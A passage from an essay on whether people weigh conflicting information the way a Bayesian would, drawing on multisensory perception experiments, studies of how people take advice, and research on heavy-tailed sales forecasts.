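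Ernst and Banks then made the ridge look slightly taller or shorter than it felt. People's judgements fell between the two heights, close to the predicted weighted average. When Ernst and Banks added noise to the picture, people relied less on sight and more on touch, by about the predicted amount. Judgements from both senses together were also more precise than those from either alone, as expected if people average the two rather than pick one.

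The conflicts in that experiment were small. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007), Konrad Körding, Ulrik Beierholm and colleagues tested larger ones by presenting flashes and sounds at various positions and asking people to locate both. People perceived a sound as closer to a nearby flash than it was, but this effect weakened as the distance between the two increased. A Bayesian model in which people are unsure whether the flash and the sound have the same source reproduced this pattern. This model has the same structure as the model of a friend who may have valued the wrong bicycle.

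Perception therefore passes both tests, with a nearly linear response to small conflicts and a slope close to the variance share. People have a lifetime of practice at combining what they see with what they feel, and they don't favor either sense the way they might favor their own opinion over someone else's.

### Heavy tails or a rule of thumb?

Someone might give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate because they are a Bayesian who expects an occasional wild error, or because they just dislike surprising advice. The students in Yaniv's experiments gave distant advice less weight, but nobody knows what errors they expected, so their behavior fits both explanations. Love and colleagues' participants could learn the machine's errors, but most of them responded linearly, as would both a Bayesian who assumes Gaussian errors and someone who averages out of habit.

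Nearby advice is a better test of whether heavy-tailed noise explains the fraction people use. With a Gaussian prior and heavy-tailed noise, the fraction is largest when the gap is smallest, but Schultze and colleagues found some of the lowest weights there. Making both distributions heavy-tailed doesn't explain why people choose one figure instead of averaging, either. If the woman and her friend both made Cauchy errors of the same scale, and she reported the most probable price instead of the mean, she would split the difference when their figures were close and have to choose between two peaks when they were far apart. But the students mostly kept their own figure when the advice was close and moved towards the advice when it was further away.

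The students' confidence fits heavy tails better. It rose most when the advice was closest to their own estimate, and in the first experiment the rise disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40 per cent away. A Gaussian Bayesian would gain the same confidence from advice at any distance. The students may have had a sensible idea of how much agreement should raise their confidence and still used a crude rule to revise their estimates.

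Sales forecasts provide a sharper test, because researchers can measure the tails of the distribution from sales data. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2025), by Tim de Silva, Eugene Larsen-Hallock, Adam Rej and David Thesmar, studies these forecasts. Firms' sales growth has heavy tails, and some of the extreme changes are temporary. A Bayesian who knew this would discount extreme news, but the forecasters overreacted to it and underreacted to ordinary news.

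A linear rule produces this pattern when the correct response is nonlinear, as the best linear rule did with a Gaussian prior and Laplace noise. De Silva and colleagues similarly explain the errors by assuming that forecasters apply a linear rule to a heavy-tailed quantity.

Their results are evidence against the hypothesis that forecasters are Bayesians who know the shape of the tails, but not against the hypothesis that they are Bayesians who wrongly believe the tails are Gaussian, since those forecasters would also move by a constant fraction. To distinguish them from people who average out of habit, researchers would need to know how likely forecasters think extreme outcomes are. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) separates revisions of a best guess from revisions of the whole probability distribution around it, and the same distinction would help here. A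 forecaster who states a heavy-tailed distribution and still moves by a constant fraction is using a rule of thumb.
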